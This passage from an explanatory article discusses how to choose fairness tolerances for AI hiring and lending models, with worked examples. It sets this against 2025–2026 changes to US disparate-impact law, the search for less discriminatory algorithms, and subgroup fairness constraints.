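President Trump rejected much of this approach in Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability regardless of an employer's likely intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) withdrew the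 copy of the Guidelines that applied to federal contractors, effective October 26.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, has its own copy of the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts, effective January 2027. It had sent the rescission to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC doesn't appear to have published a final rule by early December, so its copy apparently remains in effect.

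Rescission would remove the 80% threshold, which does not appear in Title VII itself, but private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. Employers would lose an officially accepted method of validating their tests, though the National Law Review calls it an open question whether courts would keep using the same principles.

State law also still applies. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) lists California and New Jersey among the states that have enacted or proposed rules on AI hiring tools, including requirements for bias testing, documentation or notices. Some jurisdictions prohibit tools with a disparate impact unless business necessity justifies them.

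### The dispute over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel objects mainly to the incentives that disparate-impact liability creates. Nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its decisions until the racial numbers look acceptable. The opinion's main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results itself violated Title VII.

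The office also considers validation too burdensome, since one kind of study requires an employer to document 34 "essential" items. It would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job and impose liability only when a disparity suggests that the employer probably discriminated on purpose. In the announcement, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses hire based on performance.

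In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, also wants employers to hire on merit, but sees disparate-impact law as a way to make them do so. Burrows thinks any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. An AI screener can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Looking for intent to discriminate would miss many of these cases, because an employer can buy a biased tool without knowing it is biased.

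The incentive argument applies even more directly to parity constraints than to the Guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that trains a hiring model to keep racial selection rates within a tolerance has that purpose, whether the tolerance is zero or 10 points. The opinion doesn't change the law, as the Daily Report notes, and courts may disagree with it. But since 1991 Title VII has separately barred employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, so they can't meet a tolerance on such a test by setting group thresholds.

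### A fixed gap or a share of the original gap

The simplest tolerance is a fixed difference, such as 5 points. Everyone knows the limit before training, and a regulator can apply the same limit to every lender. However, an accurate classifier will use the full difference allowed, to the disadvantage of the same group each time. The limit also has to be large enough that the available data can show whether a classifier meets it.

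*Set to Be Fair* describes a fixed limit on unfairness as difficult to calibrate and prefers a relative tolerance, which caps unfairness at a fraction $\alpha$ of the unconstrained model's unfairness.

For numerical predictions, a relative tolerance also lets a designer choose the loss of accuracy first. By the formula of Chzhen and Schreuder, it adds $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ of the error that exact parity would add. To accept a tenth of that error, the designer sets

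$$\alpha = (1-\sqrt{0.1})^2 \approx 0.47.$$

This reduces the distance between the groups' predictions by about 32%. No comparable formula exists for yes-or-no decisions.

A lender could loosen a relative tolerance by choosing a more unequal baseline model. To prevent this, a regulator could specify how lenders must train the baseline, or add a fixed limit and enforce whichever of the two is stricter.

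*Set to Be Fair* avoids both kinds of tolerance. It requires exact demographic parity but lets the classifier output several classes for each person, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. The designer must still choose the average number of classes the classifier may output. The method also doesn't suit loan decisions, because a lender can't answer an application with both "approve" and "refuse".

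### Reading a tolerance off the frontier

A designer can instead plot the accuracy–fairness frontier and look for the point where narrowing the gap further starts to add many more errors. In the example with 200 applicants, that point is a gap of 10 points. The table compares this choice with several others for the same applicants.

| Way of choosing | Gap that remains | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
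| No constraint | 50 points | 35 |
| Half of the unconstrained gap | 25 points | 40 |
| Bend in the frontier | 10 points | 43 |
| Four-fifths rule (40% and 32%) | 8 points | 44.6 |
| Fixed limit of 5 points | 5 points | 47 |
| Exact parity | 0 points | 51 |

Many frontiers have no such bend. In the earlier example of two equal groups whose chances of repaying are spread evenly, the unconstrained gap is 25 points, and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ raises the error rate by

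$$0.2\,(0.25-\varepsilon)^2.$$

This curve steepens gradually, so its shape doesn't suggest any particular stopping point.

| Tolerance | Added errors per 10,000 applicants | Errors saved by one more point of tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 20 | About 4 |
| 10 points | 45 | About 6 |
| 5 points | 80 | About 8 |
| 0 (exact parity) | 125 | About 10 |

The last column gives the Lagrange multiplier in errors per point. A lender willing to make up to 6 extra errors per 10,000 applicants to narrow the gap by another point should choose a tolerance of about 10 points. One willing to make 8 should choose 5 points, and one willing to make 10 or more should choose exact parity.

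The frontier shows how many errors each point of tightening adds, but someone still has to decide how many are worth accepting. Using the frontier is the most informative way to choose the tolerance because the lender has to state that judgment openly.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third step of a disparate-impact case suggests a way to choose the tolerance without setting a number for the gap. The employer holds performance fixed and looks for the model with the least disparity.

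This is possible because many different models can be equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that equally accurate models can select different people and so differ in their disparate impact. It also notes that several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory models. Some scholars argue that firms have a duty to search for them before anyone sues. As *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) summarizes their argument, an employer can hardly call a model necessary if an equally accurate one with less disparity is readily available. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that having a choice of models may oblige developers to justify the one they pick.

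*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) relates less discriminatory alternatives to the accuracy–fairness frontier. Suppose a lender's model makes 43 expected errors on the 200 applicants and has a 30-point gap. The smallest gap possible with 43 errors is 10 points, so a less discriminatory alternative exists. But if the lender already uses the most accurate rule, with 35 errors and a 50-point gap, no equally accurate rule has a smaller gap, and searching for an alternative would leave the gap unchanged. Such a search removes only disparity that does not improve accuracy, whereas a tolerance can require the lender to give up some accuracy to reduce the gap further.

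How much the search achieves also depends on what counts as equal performance. The Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in its cost, and would reject one whose effectiveness is reasonably debatable. A small measured loss of accuracy could then defeat a claim. A court that ignored a loss of half a percentage point would in effect set a tolerance on accuracy instead of on the gap between groups. The office agrees, however, that refusing an alternative with no downside makes it more likely that the discrimination was intentional.

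A developer also needs to know when to stop looking for a model with a smaller gap. Retraining a model with a different random seed, the number that determines its random starting point, can change its disparate impact while leaving accuracy about the same. If a developer has trained 99 models this way, the next one has a 1 in 100 chance of having a smaller gap than all of them, barring ties, but this doesn't limit how much smaller the gap could be. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) provides a stopping rule with a high-probability upper bound on the improvement that further retraining could bring. A developer could show this bound to a court, but it covers only continued retraining, so a plaintiff might still find a better alternative by using different features or another kind of model.

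### What a group tolerance leaves open for subgroups

A model can meet any of these tolerances for race and sex separately while treating some combinations of the two very differently. Suppose applicants are split equally among four subgroups, the men and women of two races. A lender approves all the men of the first race and all the women of the second, and refuses everyone else. The selection rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so both gaps are zero, yet two of the four subgroups get no loans.

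In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed limiting the disparity in a very large collection of subgroups at once, such as all those that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes. For demographic parity, every subgroup $g$ in the collection must satisfy

$$P(g)\,\big|P(\hat Y=1) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid g)\big| \le \gamma,$$

where $P(g)$ is the subgroup's share of all applicants. In the example above, each subgroup is 25% of applicants and 50 points from the overall rate. The left-hand side is 0.125, so a limit of 0.01 would rule out the lender's policy.

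The formula multiplies the gap by the subgroup's size, so it allows much larger gaps in small subgroups. The table uses 10,000 applicants, an overall selection rate of 40% and $\gamma = 0.01$.

| Share of applicants | People in subgroup | Gap allowed | Lowest selection rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 points | 38% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 points | 30% |
| 5% | 500 | 20 points | 20% |
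| 2.5% | 250 | 40 points | 0% |

In each row, the subgroup can get up to 100 fewer loans than it would at the overall rate. That is 100 of the 2,000 loans expected for the largest subgroup, and all of the loans expected for the smallest.

Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by its size mainly because very small subgroups in a sample will show large gaps by chance. In a subgroup of 100 people, a selection rate near 40% has a margin of error of almost 10 points. If those people are 1% of the sample, the weighted gap has a margin of only about 0.1 points. An unweighted limit would be impossible to verify for many subgroups. Five protected attributes with four values each define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 applicants would average about 10 people per combination.

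The subgroups are still hard to search with weighting. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that finding the worst-treated one is as hard as a learning problem known to be intractable in the worst case, though ordinary training methods often handle it in practice. Kearns and colleagues use a game much like the one in the reductions method, in which a learner looks for an accurate classifier and an auditor looks for the subgroup that most exceeds the limit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that their further study in 2019 found frequent subgroup violations in models that met the usual group constraints.

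The Uniform Guidelines ask employers to check for adverse impact only in groups that make up at least 2% of the local labor force or of the employer's own workforce, so the four-fifths rule fully protects a group just above that cutoff and gives no protection to one just below it. Under the weighted limit, protection declines gradually as groups get smaller, but in the table, groups as large as 2.5% already have none. A designer concerned about a particular small group can give it a separate, unweighted tolerance and collect extra data on its members to check that the model meets that tolerance.
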